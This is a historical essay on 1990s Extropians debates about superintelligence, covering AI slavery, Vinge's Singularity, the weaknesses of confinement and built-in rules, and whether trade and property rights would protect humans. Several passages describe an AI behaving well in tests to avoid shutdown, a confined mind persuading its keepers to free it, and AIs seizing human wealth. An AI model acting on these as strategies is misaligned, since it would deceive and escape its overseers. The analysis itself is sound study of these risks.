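More's main argument against central planning also weakens when the planner is a superintelligence. He held that no group of experts could understand the endless complexity of an economy. In 1998 he added that this economy was "composed of other individuals like themselves". A superintelligence would not be like the humans it managed, so it might be able to plan for them even if it could not plan for other superintelligences, just as human experts cannot plan for other humans.

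Edward O'Connell, a science-fiction writer who called himself "only barely Extropian", drew the bleakest conclusion. He wrote in July 1993 that if you believed in spontaneous order and took the proper perspective, nothing was ultimately a problem, including everyone's death after replacement by superior AIs and the "recycling" of the biosphere by grey goo (runaway self-copying nanomachines). He was teasing, but the theory as More stated it gave no grounds for rejecting his conclusion, because an order can be spontaneous and highly productive with no humans in it.

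### "Enslaved AIs"

More wrote that coercion was unacceptable even for the good of the whole, and that extropians sought neither to rule nor to be ruled. If an artificial mind is a person, this principle seems to forbid controlling it. But list members used the word "slave" freely. Moravec described his future robots as "literal-minded slaves", and Hanson, in a review of Moravec, imagined owners spending their robot slaves' wages.

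In a message of 26 July 1993 titled "Enslaved AIs", Steve Witham discussed a proposal to control AIs by copying and culling them, presumably by running many copies and keeping the obedient ones. Witham had called this "very powerful and monstrous". Perry Metzger replied that he didn't put it past humans or their successors to find a way to do it, if one existed. Witham agreed, but doubted they would have time to use it before leaked copies of AIs came to dominate the economy.

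The same people argued about the mechanism under another heading, "Wage Competition", in the Extropians Digest of 27 July. Witham said the simplest version of Moravec's conditioning modules was a pleasure button in the owner's hand. He argued that owner, button and slave would then form a single system, and that if the slave had nearly all the intelligence in it, the owner would become a small subsystem that the slave would learn to manipulate. Moravec protested that he meant a program inside the robot that would respond to its owner's happiness.

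McCluskey answered that this depended on how people built the first AIs. If programmers designed a mind piece by piece, he could imagine adding such a module and keeping the machine enslaved. He thought two other routes, uploading humans and building connectionist systems, were more promising. He thought uploaded humans would clearly refuse. Connectionist systems are networks of simple units that learn from experience. Their builders would create intelligence by rewarding independent thought throughout the system, which he thought fit poorly with rewarding servility. Conditioning would take far more effort in such systems, and he could not think how anyone would verify that it had worked.

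These objections are mostly about whether control is feasible. O'Connell raised the moral objection more clearly. He imagined a man who uploads himself, fills a dungeon with copies and makes them do work he dislikes. If a mind is its owner's property, the man has done nothing wrong. O'Connell noticed that extropians hated both coercion and attempts to save people from themselves, and that these two hatreds conflicted in this case. He sided with the copies and proposed liberators who would hunt down plantations of enslaved copies.

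Five years later a list member asked Hanson why his paper on economic growth with machine intelligence assumed slavery for sentient beings. *Re: Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) quotes his answer that it did not, and that the results were the same either way. Mike Lorrey thought machine slavery preferable "at least at first", because it would make biological humans as rich as aristocrats. He also expected many kinds of AIs, over 90% of them less intelligent than a monkey, and thought it silly to grant them all sovereignty. In *PHIL* (1999), a contributor to the list was glad that so many extropians championed freedom, but distinguished minds that choose their own agendas from programs built for one purpose.

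The moral case against enslaving a mind may well be right, but it is not evidence of how that mind would behave once free. A freed slave usually already had human sympathies, whereas a machine would have whatever motives resulted from how it was built. One could also oppose controlling a machine and still try to build one that wanted to help from the start, as Moravec had hoped to do with his built-in laws, though Yudkowsky would object to building in values as well.

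### From helpful tools to helpful minds

Much of this optimism rested on the record of technology, which on balance has made people healthier and richer. That record is a sensible guide for ordinary devices. When Elias Israel asked in July 1993 how anyone could trust software that controlled machines floating through living tissue, Nick Szabo replied that a single machine could do little harm, and that engineers could test the machines in other mammals and make the dangerous functions fail safe. Szabo may have been too relaxed, but his reasons concerned the devices themselves.

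The record looks good partly because people have discarded many of the tools that hurt them. It shows that we are fairly good at choosing among tools that do nothing to avoid being discarded. A machine with goals of its own might behave well during tests just to avoid being switched off, since it could rarely achieve its goals afterward. Szabo's procedure would then pass a dangerous machine. More's later proactionary principle, which asks people to weigh the costs of restricting a technology as seriously as its risks, doesn't solve this problem, because the risks of such a machine are hard to estimate from the history of tools.

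Extropians also knew that governments were human creations that pursued their own ends, and they did not expect governments to become kinder as they grew more capable.

One contributor to the 1998 thread attributed human materialism to evolved nest-building instincts and asked why an AI would have material wants unless people programmed them in. "What does an AI need anyway???" he wrote. "More disk space???" This is a good argument against assuming that machines will be acquisitive by nature. But almost any goal gives a machine some use for resources, and in Moravec's forecast machines consumed the Earth for matter to compute with.

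Extropians had a better reply in their own principles, although More did not present it as an argument about AI. He expected power to be distributed among many agents, and he praised "social parallel processing", in which people try many solutions at once. Applied to AI, this means that many makers would introduce machines gradually, starting with weak ones. Machines that cheated or injured people would lose customers, or other agents would stop them while that was still possible. People would keep discarding bad machines much as they discard bad tools. Lorrey's taxonomy, in which most AIs are stupid, fits this picture.

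If progress is slow enough, the reply is strong. Witham's leak shows how the argument could fail, because a million copies of one AI are not independent agents and may all have the same goal. Competition also selects for whatever buyers reward. As machines came to do more of the buying, competition would favour machines useful to other machines, and human customers would matter less.

In July 1993, Hanson asked the list to begin with what could go wrong, because "a few big downsides" can outweigh many upsides. His own list of upcoming problems included "insolent AI", world government and the torture of copied minds, and he said he was less interested in hearing what people did not worry about. McCluskey replied ten days later that he was most concerned that somebody would create AIs harmful to the human race before he and his friends could upload. He thought the harm could come from hostility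 or from the kind of indifference people show to ants.

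## 1993–1998: Vernor Vinge's doubts and the replies to them

In March 1993, a few months before McCluskey described his fears to the list, Vernor Vinge raised similar ones at a NASA symposium. The extropians took the word "Singularity" from Vinge, but his essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), was an odd text for optimists to adopt. Vinge argued that people would soon create minds greater than their own and could neither prevent this nor control the result. He did not claim to know whether the result would be good.

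### Four routes and a race

Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that were "awake" and smarter than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman. Finally, biologists might improve the human brain. The first three routes depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades, so he expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He kept to those dates seventeen years later in *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), his notes for a talk.

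Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. At a workshop on thinking machines in August 1992, most participants agreed with Moravec that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed. If so, the computers of the day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. Vinge thought that in that case hardware would level off early in the twenty-first century, and people would enjoy a golden age with no further progress.

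Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, it was unavoidable. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, so a country that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else made the advance first. He expected this to hold even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it.

This is less certain than Vinge made it sound. Each earlier step rewards whoever takes it, but the last may not, if he was right that nobody could control the resulting mind. A government that believed him would have reason to want a ban that also bound itself, but it would still have to check on its rivals, and suspicion could keep the race going. In 1998 Vinge described two states that each believe the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on each other, the race speeds up, and in the final hours both take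 very big risks. He thought this might be "a real extinction event". In this scenario, haste is enough to cause the disaster, even if nobody builds a hostile machine.

### The locked house and the willing slave

Good had made his forecast conditional on the first ultraintelligent machine being docile. Vinge replied that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Drexler had suggested that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them physically or building rules into them, but Vinge rejected both methods.

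Confinement means keeping a superintelligence under control by limiting its contact with the world. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to outside data, by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could think for ten years while the masters lived through

10 years ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 5 minutes.

Vinge wrote that, over years, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The masters keep the prisoner for his advice, so they will act on some of it, and they have much less time to examine it than he had to prepare it.

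Vinge overlooked that the masters control when and how fast the machine runs. They could run it slowly, pause it between answers, or ask only for things that are much easier to check than to find, such as mathematical proofs. He might have answered that a slow machine would lose to a rival's fast one. But confinement would then fail because people would not accept that disadvantage, whereas Vinge called confinement itself "intrinsically impractical".

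The story also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which readers will readily accept because they would want to leave themselves. A machine might have no such wish, or might want to get out to cure diseases. Even if Vinge is right that confinement would fail, what the machine would do outside remains unknown. In 2002 Yudkowsky role-played the situation with volunteers, but these tests are evidence about human keepers, not about how a freed machine would behave.

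Vinge objected that built-in rules like Asimov's laws, if strict enough to be safe, would make a machine clearly less able than one without them. Competing companies and armies would therefore favour the more dangerous models.

Vinge's argument works best against rules that forbid a machine to do something, because each prohibition removes an option. It is weaker against Moravec's conditioning modules, which were supposed to determine what the robot liked. A robot that enjoys pleasing its owner loses little if it can't rob him. Buyers also pay extra for products that don't injure them. Vinge did not estimate how much ability a machine would lose by being made safe. A safe machine that was two per cent slower might sell very well in an ordinary market, but in a race for permanent military supremacy a general might drop the rules to avoid the same loss.

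Vinge was sorry to give up Asimov's dream of machines governed by built-in rules. He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, able to grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time to itself. People would live in a universe they never really understood, "filled with benevolent gods", and Vinge thought one of his own wishes might be to become one of them. The phrase describes what people would get if such rules worked, though out of context it looks like a prophecy. It comes immediately after his argument that competition would defeat the rules. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), the version he published in *Whole Earth Review* that winter, does not mention the gods.

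### Fast minds and deep minds

Vinge described two ways a mind could surpass ours. A weakly superhuman mind is like a human one but faster. The prisoner in the house is only weakly superhuman, and Vinge guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a millionfold speed, three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years of experience. Strong superhumanity requires a better kind of mind. Vinge found it hard to say what this would be like, but he used a dog to show how it differs from speed alone. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at enormous speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

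A speeded-up human would presumably still have human motives, so biography and history would be some guide to whether it would be benevolent. They would be little help with a strongly superhuman mind, which might share none of those motives. Vinge thought most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the world after the Singularity.

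Vinge thought a posthuman world could be "pretty bad". Physical extinction of humanity was one possibility, but perhaps not the most frightening one. He asked readers to consider the different ways people relate to animals. He wrote that a posthuman world would still have many jobs for minds of about human ability, for example inside devices or as low-level parts of larger minds. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be very like people, except for a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in 1993. These minds might be the nearest thing left to human beings.

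At the other extreme, in Vinge's best case, humans would become their own successors, and their knowledge of their roots would temper any injustice. They would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even giving them the false appearance of being masters of godlike slaves.

Vinge asserted that the outcome was uncertain, not that superintelligence would be hostile. His phrase "beyond any hope of control" sounds like a threat, but things we can't control may still turn out well. None of the bad futures he described requires a machine that hates people. In one of them, larger minds find a use for smaller ones. His uncertainty still counts against the optimists, because if he was right, nobody was in a position to know enough about a superintelligence's motives to expect benevolence or to be sure of doom.

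### A rule for treating inferiors

Vinge mentioned one principle that might protect humans, a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he credited to Good and paraphrased as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s but could not find the source, and he asked readers for help in his notes. He called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said most of his friends did not believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate".

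It is easy to see why. Ordinary reciprocity pays because the person you help can help you later. Under the Meta-Golden Rule, the reward has to come from somebody else. Suppose there are three minds, one strong, one middling and one weak, and the middling mind can spare the weak one at a cost of c. The weak mind cannot repay it, so sparing it pays only if

q × b > c,

where b is the value to the middling mind of being spared by the strong one, and q is how much its own kindness raises the probability that this will happen.

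The strong mind needs some reason to reward kindness, or q is zero. It might have one if it expected a still stronger mind to judge it in the same way. But a mind that knows it is the strongest expects no such judgment, so the mind just below it gains nothing by being kind, and neither does the next, all the way down to us. Self-interest therefore supports the rule only if minds suspect that there is always a stronger one above them. Moravec's idea that the Exes would watch one another's conduct faces a similar difficulty.

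Vinge suggested that if humans could follow the rule, that would be some evidence of how plausible such kindness was in the universe. People sometimes protect animals that can give them nothing in return, but they also keep animals in factory farms. Either way, this is evidence about a species that evolved to care for helpless young, and a machine need not have that history. Vinge cut both the rule and the mention of the gods from the magazine version.

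### Amplifying people, and ethics afterwards

Vinge thought that even if nobody could prevent the Singularity, people might still be able to choose how it started. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, though he admitted that it might not be clear which way to push. He favoured more work on intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence with technology instead of building a separate artificial mind. He thought this would probably be easier than working out what people really are and then making machines to match, because the human mind already contains solutions to the hardest development problems. His suggestions included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, office networks that made a group more effective than its members, and direct links to the brain. He noted that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help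 stroke victims who could otherwise only choose from menus.

Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer, because it lets people take part. After listing proposals for it, he was sure only that it might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that evolution has taught humans to regard competition as deadly, and that a creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". This is a serious problem for anyone who trusted superintelligence as long as it began as a person. But evolution also produced human sympathy, which a creature built from scratch might lack.

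Vinge saw another difficulty with relying on former humans. He argued that a mind that stays the same size cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop. It would have to grow, and he asked what sympathy it could have, once it was great enough, for the person it had originally been. If an uploaded person might lose sympathy for her earlier self, the people who used to know her can hardly count on keeping it.

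At the end of the essay, Vinge turned to ethics. He thought the new era was too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil, because that frame assumes isolated, unchanging minds joined by slow links such as speech. After the Singularity, minds might copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit a problem. He still expected some notions of ethics to apply, and saw hints of them in Good's rule and perhaps in rules that would distinguish self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under such bandwidth rules, unaltered humans, who can communicate only by speaking and writing, would be about as "other" as possible. Vinge didn't say what the rules would mean for people who declined to change.

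Vinge was more hopeful in a short essay for a British science-fiction convention in 1996, which he attached to his replies in the later discussion. He acknowledged that people who reason from our treatment of animals have much to fear, but he preferred two other models, bacteria and companies. Bacteria trade genes across a very wide range of types, so the losers in a competition often contribute to later solutions. Companies that fail leave behind knowledge and staff that others can use. If posthuman minds had similarly loose boundaries, he wrote, theirs "need not be a cruel world". But in both models, mainly the information survives. Employees outlive a failed company, whereas a person whose memories a larger mind has absorbed may not survive as an individual. Vinge knew that the prospect would still frighten people, because it undermines the idea of a persistent self.

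### The discussion of 1998

In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to critique Vinge's idea, and thirteen commented, according to his *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge replied to them, and for two weeks in September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list. Good, Drexler, Moravec and Minsky were invited but did not comment. Much of the argument concerned economic growth and computer speed, but several contributors considered what posthumans would do with everyone else.

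The commentators objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand us because they cannot think abstractly, while humans can and already know a good deal about possible minds. He complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking further. Vinge retreated to a milder claim, that progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He said he liked to speculate about superhumans anyway, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow. On the first full day of the open discussion, Hanson (1998) accepted in *Singularity* that Vinge had not meant "unknowable" literally.

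In the selection of posts from Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Finney gave the most careful answer on this point. He considered the common analogy that posthumans will be to humans as humans are to insects. Insects don't understand anything, he wrote, but their instincts contain a simple model of the world that works fairly well on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including some people who would try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches thrive around people. Humans might likewise predict a few simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

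This argument is persuasive up to a point, but a butterfly's instincts help only with dangers that resemble the ones its ancestors survived. A butterfly can flee from a net, but it can't foresee that somebody will drain its meadow to build a supermarket. Habitat loss kills butterflies even when the landowners have nothing against them. The dangers Vinge had in mind were mostly of this second kind.

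Two commentators thought people could shape the answer in advance. Bostrom argued that the makers of a superintelligence could influence its values, so one could predict a lot from what they wanted, unless they made a serious mistake. The novelist David Brin returned to the idea of parents and children, writing that a good parent wants his children to be better than he is, even if it is poignant to imagine them or their grandchildren living almost like gods. He hoped these descendants would sometimes pause and admit that we had been pretty good "for souped-up cavemen". Unlike Moravec, Brin did not take the family relationship for granted, and he asked whether people could design artificial successors to think of themselves as human, or whether humans would simply become obsolete. Even successors who thought of themselves as human might treat us badly, as humans have often treated one another.

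Yudkowsky argued that the Singularity was both good and practically inevitable. Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this but distrusted the feeling. He observed that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He wrote to Brin that his own version of the Singularity unfortunately did not rule out the destruction of humanity as a side effect.

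Others hoped that posthumans would leave people alone. Michael Nielsen, a quantum physicist, doubted that superintelligent machines would necessarily want to dominate the things that humans care about. He pointed out that humans and bacteria both have some claim to rule the Earth, because they occupy different niches. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. But he added that "second and third rate superhumans" might still be stuck in our part of the universe. In one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, Lorrey told the list not to feel bad, since there would always be "niches and reservations" for individuals at every level. He compared these to the niches that modern culture leaves for "savages".

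The remaining reply was that superintelligences would need humans. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford expected them to depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Max More thought a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies to change anything, and would have to work mostly at their pace. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge disagreed with Benford because he thought it plausible that such beings would soon have their own infrastructure. If so, their dependence on humans would protect people only until that infrastructure was in place.

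Vinge told More that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one. But when he ranked the possibilities by likelihood for the list that September, in a post that Finney and colleagues include, he put a very fast transition first. He put no Singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage complexity. He had still not settled the matter in April 2005, when he told a conference of computer specialists that a transition lasting hours or days sounded "tailor made for nightmares". If it took years, he said, there might be time to plan and "to create good feeling with the new entities" (Vinge 2005).

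## 1994–2001: The argument that trade and property rights would protect humans

Benford and More expected superintelligences to depend on people, at least for a while. A bolder argument held that humans would be safe even among machines that were not kind and did not need them. A superintelligence that was better than humans at everything could still profit by trading with them, and it would respect their property because the same laws protected its own. Robin Hanson, who left AI research for economics in the 1990s, developed this argument most carefully. Other members of the Extropians list debated parts of it in threads about wages and automation.

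### Chips and loaves

The case for trade rests on comparative advantage, an idea that goes back to the economist David Ricardo. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than its trading partner does. Suppose an AI and a human can each spend an hour making computer chips or baking bread.

| | Chips in an hour | Loaves in an hour | Chips given up per loaf |
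|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but it gives up four times as many chips as the human does for each loaf it bakes. If they trade at one chip per loaf, the human can bake two loaves in an hour and sell them for two chips, when she could have made only one chip in that time. The AI gives two chips for loaves it would have had to forgo four chips to bake. Both gain, but the AI gains only two chips from her hour of work, which it could make itself in 72 seconds.

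In April 1998 Paul Hughes asked the list what jobs would remain for the hundreds of millions of people automation would displace. Dan Fabulich replied with a similar example. Ten robots could make 100 cars or 100 supercomputers in a day, and ten humans could make 80 cars or 50 supercomputers. If the humans make cars and the robots make supercomputers, society gets 80 cars and 100 supercomputers. If they swap, it gets 100 cars and only 50 supercomputers. Fabulich thought it "profoundly unlikely" that robots would have a comparative advantage in everything. It is impossible, because the group that gives up fewer supercomputers to make each car must give up more cars to make each supercomputer. But his example assumes that humans are four fifths as good as robots at building cars, which is generous if the robots are superintelligent.

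Paul Whitmore had made much the same claim in the "Wage Competition" thread of July 1993, when he suggested that humans could specialise in choosing among goods. This would work only if somebody wanted what the humans sold, and Moravec doubted that machines would. In the chapter that list members were discussing that week in the Extropians Digest, he wrote that "no-nonsense robots will not engage in frivolous consumption", so the money they earned would never return to the people who sold services. Hanson answered that the robots' owners would do the spending. That is a good answer as long as robots have owners, but a machine with no owner and no use for what humans sell would gain nothing by buying it at any price.

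### Trade or theft

Ricardo's result shows that trading beats not trading, but not that it beats theft. The human in the example occupies land and uses energy. If the AI could make more than 2 chips an hour with them, it would gain more by taking them than by buying her bread, provided it lost nothing in taking them. Hard bargaining could raise its gain from trade to at most 3 chips per hour of her work, because she would refuse any price below half a chip per loaf. A second AI on her land, running on her electricity at 4% of the first one's speed, would make more than that.

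The comparison gets worse for her as machines improve. If the AI becomes ten times as productive at both jobs, it still gives up two chips for each loaf it makes, so it still gains two chips from her hour, which it can now make in about seven seconds. Her land and electricity would yield ten times as many chips as before.

In August 1999, Julian Assange, who later founded WikiLeaks, wrote on the list that only religious faith could lead anyone to expect superintelligences to do anything with humanity but "grind it up for spare atoms". Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, asked him about the law of comparative advantage, and another member asked what that was. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *SI Comparative Advantage*, explained it loosely by pointing to shoe factories that had moved to Asia for cheap labour. He then imagined superintelligences as heavy as stars, whose advantages would depend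 on factors such as the size of their star and their distance from the radiation at the centre of the galaxy. He expected them to divide up resources through contracts made long in advance, because changing course would be hard for such massive objects, and he did not include humans among the parties.

Sandberg (1999), writing under the same title the next day, made a better case. He doubted that the first superintelligence would become an "instant god". He expected minds to improve gradually and to save time by hiring others. A mind busy redesigning itself, for example, might pay somebody with an old "cognitive core" to write its new user interface. The economy would then include entities at every level, from the superintelligences down to the "ants", each with partners and competitors nearly as strong as itself. Sandberg thought that this "disfavours eating people". It would restrain the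 strongest minds from eating one another. However, the people at the bottom would be safe only while the minds just above them valued their work more than their resources, and the rest of the economy could continue without them.

About a week later, a member who posted as "hibbert" claimed that every trader would be worse off if the worst producers stopped producing. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees "are not famous for migrating to janitorial jobs". Nobody hires chimpanzees as cleaners because training and supervising them would cost more than their cleaning is worth. Similarly, in the example, an AI that spends more than 72 seconds explaining how it wants its bread loses money on the hour. Yudkowsky added that the claim fails if the worst producers are using resources that the best producers could use better, which is the point about land and electricity.

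Trade doesn't guarantee anyone a living either. Suppose that running an AI costs $10 an hour and that anybody can build more. Competition brings the price of a loaf down to 20 cents, and the human earns 40 cents an hour. She still has her comparative advantage in bread, but she has to pay for flour, an oven and housing while AIs bid against her for land and energy. If the cost of running an AI halves, so does her wage. Fabulich had written that people would be fine as long as wages did not fall faster than prices. He expected prices to fall as fast, though Hanson had already given reasons to expect otherwise.

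### A million contract lawyers

In the March 1994 *Extropy* article *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson considered what would happen if people learned to copy brains into computers before they learned to write an artificial mind. After nine years in AI research, he thought this quite likely. An engineer can move a program to a new machine without understanding how the program works, and Hanson thought a mind might be copied in the same way.

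Uploads would be cheap to copy, and Hanson used the example of a contract lawyer to show how this would lower wages. A lender pays for the copy's computer and body, and the copy repays the loan from her wages. The lawyer may agree to this if she expects the copy to find life worth living after the repayments, and she can keep agreeing to more copies until wages are too low. Even if only a few lawyers reason this way, the wage for contract law falls to nearly the lowest that any one of them will accept, and a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of that one person. Lenders would look for capable people who valued life even when it was hard, so such people would multiply fastest. Hanson expected wages to fall for ordinary humans as well.

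He also expected total wealth to rise. Someone who owned shares in the firms that lent to uploads could stop working and still get richer. He therefore advised readers to depend less on their own labour by buying mutual funds and real estate and selling fractions of their future wages. If voters demanded compensation, he thought governments should tax uploads and copies rather than ban them.

Hanson had given the list similar advice in 1993, and Moravec replied in the Extropians Digest that not everybody could take it. He wrote that some of one's own relatives would probably fail if they had to live by investing, and that clever investors can also blunder or be unlucky. He asked how Hanson would reduce the inequality once somebody had lost all their savings and could earn hardly anything by working. Hanson's proposal would need charity or taxes to support such people, much as Moravec's did.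 Selling one's future wages would also raise little money if buyers shared Hanson's expectation that wages would fall.

When the subject came up again in July 2000, Hanson argued that the first uploads would mostly be corporate projects, because companies could afford the procedure long before most individuals, and that these uploads would have the advantage in filling jobs. Hal Finney worried about the quality of the uploads' lives. Bradbury told Hanson that people who expected copies to price them out of the market would want a significant return before they accepted copying. Another member thought falling wages "at worst a non-issue", because people would on average become wealthier if every new mind produced more than it consumed. However, average wealth could rise even if people without capital went hungry.

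### The growth model

Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, announced to the list that he had finally done a formal analysis. The finished paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), starts from a standard equation for the output of an economy:

Y = T × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᶜ

Here Y is output, T the general level of technology, L labour, M ordinary computers, and K all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. Hanson's one unusual step was to define labour as the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them.

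At first such machines cost too much for anyone to build. Computers help human workers, and wages rise with output per person, as they have in the past. Eventually computers become cheap enough for machine workers to be profitable, and investors build more of these workers until they earn no more than any other computer. Humans and machines doing the same work earn the same wage, so human wages now fall as fast as computer prices. If those prices halve every two years, a salary of $30,000 drops below $1,000 within ten years.

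Hanson chose what he considered conservative numbers: exponents of 0.25 for labour, 0.5 for capital and 0.02 for computers, with technology improving by 1% a year and the human population growing by 1.5%. Computer prices that halve every two years fall at a continuous rate of about 34.7% a year. Without machine intelligence, the economy grows each year by

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3%.

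With machine intelligence, labour grows as fast as people can build computers, so its 0.25 joins the computers' 0.02:

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45%.

World output then doubles in about 18 months instead of 16 years.

Hanson checked how much this depended on his assumptions. Customers might insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps as a mark of status. If that kept human labour's exponent at 0.05, output would double every 27 months and human wages would rise with it. If machines took over jobs one kind at a time, wages could rise for a long time before collapsing, so rising wages today are no evidence against the forecast. The change might also be quick; in one example, machines go from doing a quarter of all kinds of job to three quarters in four years. When he let technology improve with experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.24 was enough to make growth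 accelerate without end.

In the paper, Hanson accepted that wages might fall below what a human needs to survive. His remedy was again for humans to own capital. If they keep a constant fraction of all capital, their incomes grow with the economy. The economist Bryan Caplan later summarized Hanson's view on Econlib, writing that both robots and humans would earn subsistence wages, but humans would live well from their land, capital and robots.

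Keeping a constant fraction of total wealth takes discipline. A family whose wealth grew by 40% a year in Hanson's economy would see its share halve about every fourteen years. The family would still be getting much richer, so its shrinking share could hurt it only if something it had to buy, such as land, rose in price along with the economy.

Lorrey objected that the paper confused averages with wages. He pointed out that if humans earn $30,000 and an equal number of machines earn nothing, the average falls to $15,000 even though no human's pay has fallen. His arithmetic was right, but an employer who can get the same work from a machine has no reason to keep paying the human $30,000, whether or not the machine is a slave.

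Yudkowsky doubted that machine intelligence would arrive as gradually as the model assumed. If it did, he wrote, the result would probably be "the violent death of a significant fraction of mankind". He cited Mark Gubrud's argument that rival powers with fully automated arms production would feel pressure to strike first. Hanson answered that technology already changed much faster than it had a thousand years earlier, and that it wasn't clear wars were worse. He also asked how a forecast of war conflicted with his own forecasts of growth and wages. War would not contradict those forecasts, but it would matter a great deal to anyone who planned to live on investments. The model assumes that investors can collect what machines earn, either because the machines repay their debts or because the investors own them. Because Hanson assumed that human property would be secure, the model can't be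 used as evidence that it would be.

### Short people and tall people

In 1994, Hanson argued against the fear that uploads would refuse to repay their loans and take everything by force. He asked readers to imagine short people rising up one night to kill all the tall people. Most societies contain many groups that could seize power if their members could coordinate, he argued, but such revolts are rare. Short people know that if they kill the tall people tonight, "all the blond people might go next week", and they also have tall friends. A footnote extends the argument to any AI capable of wanting to revolt.

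This is the most important part of the argument, because it could protect humans whose work was worthless. It depends on how much the AIs fear the precedent. Suppose humans own a fraction h of all wealth, and the AIs can seize it without a fight and share it out in proportion to what they already have. Suppose also that doing so raises by q the probability that each AI will later lose everything in the same way. Together the AIs had 1 − h of the total, and they can now expect to keep 1 − q of it, so the seizure pays if

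q < h.

Even a small risk of ruin should deter the AIs from seizing human wealth if humans own a thousandth of the world's total, but if humans own half, the AIs would expect to profit even at a 40% risk. This is a problem for Hanson's advice, because the capital that lets people live without wages also gives the AIs more reason to deny them legal protection.

The size of q depends on whether the AIs expect the exclusion to stop at humans. Height makes a poor dividing line because it is a matter of degree, and anyone who is safe now may belong to the next minority. Biology makes a much better one, because a rule that only minds running on computers can own property would be clear and would exclude no AI. The AIs could keep their contracts and courts as before. Hanson also compared the uploads to children, who could in principle stop paying for their parents' Social Security. But children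 have a reason to keep paying that AIs lack, since children expect to be old one day and no AI expects to become human.

Hanson knew that a sharp division was dangerous. He observed that conflicts involving neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities or slaves had been far more common than conflicts between tall and short people. He concluded that uploads should live among ordinary people and borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property, all of which Moravec's scheme for robots and Exes had included. Shared institutions would help, since a coalition that cancelled human claims might ruin the AIs that had lent to humans or owned companies with them. But a careful coalition could compensate those AIs from what it took from humans.

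Friendship between humans and uploads looks harder to arrange. In the same essay, Hanson described uploads 7 millimetres tall who think about 260 times as fast as ordinary people, so a minute's chat with a human would last more than four hours for them. He also expected fast uploads to form communities that standardised on their own speed, which would lead towards the segregation he warned against.

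The argument also requires many AIs with conflicting interests. Dan Clemmensen expected the first superintelligence to be one person working with a computer. That person could improve the computer so rapidly that he saw no reason to assume a second superintelligence would follow. A single superintelligence would have no other AIs whose property rights it needed to respect, and a million copies that all want the same thing may not need property law among themselves. Hanson and Yudkowsky later argued at length about whether one machine could get so far ahead, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

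Even Fabulich, who had explained about a week earlier how humans would sell cars to the robots, did not rely on the law to protect humans. Hughes (1998), in *Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans*, held that people should ask whether machines would give rights to humans. Fabulich thought the question moot because humans would have no say in the answer and could not predict it. But his argument about trade depended on the answer, because a seller with no rights can't insist on payment.

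### The price of sunlight

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), answering people who thought superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. A superintelligence might surround the Sun with machinery to collect its energy, and leaving a gap for Earth would reduce the energy it collected by about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky compared this to $77 from the fortune of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with about $170 billion. He argued that a superintelligence would not spare the sunlight just because the loss was small, as Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

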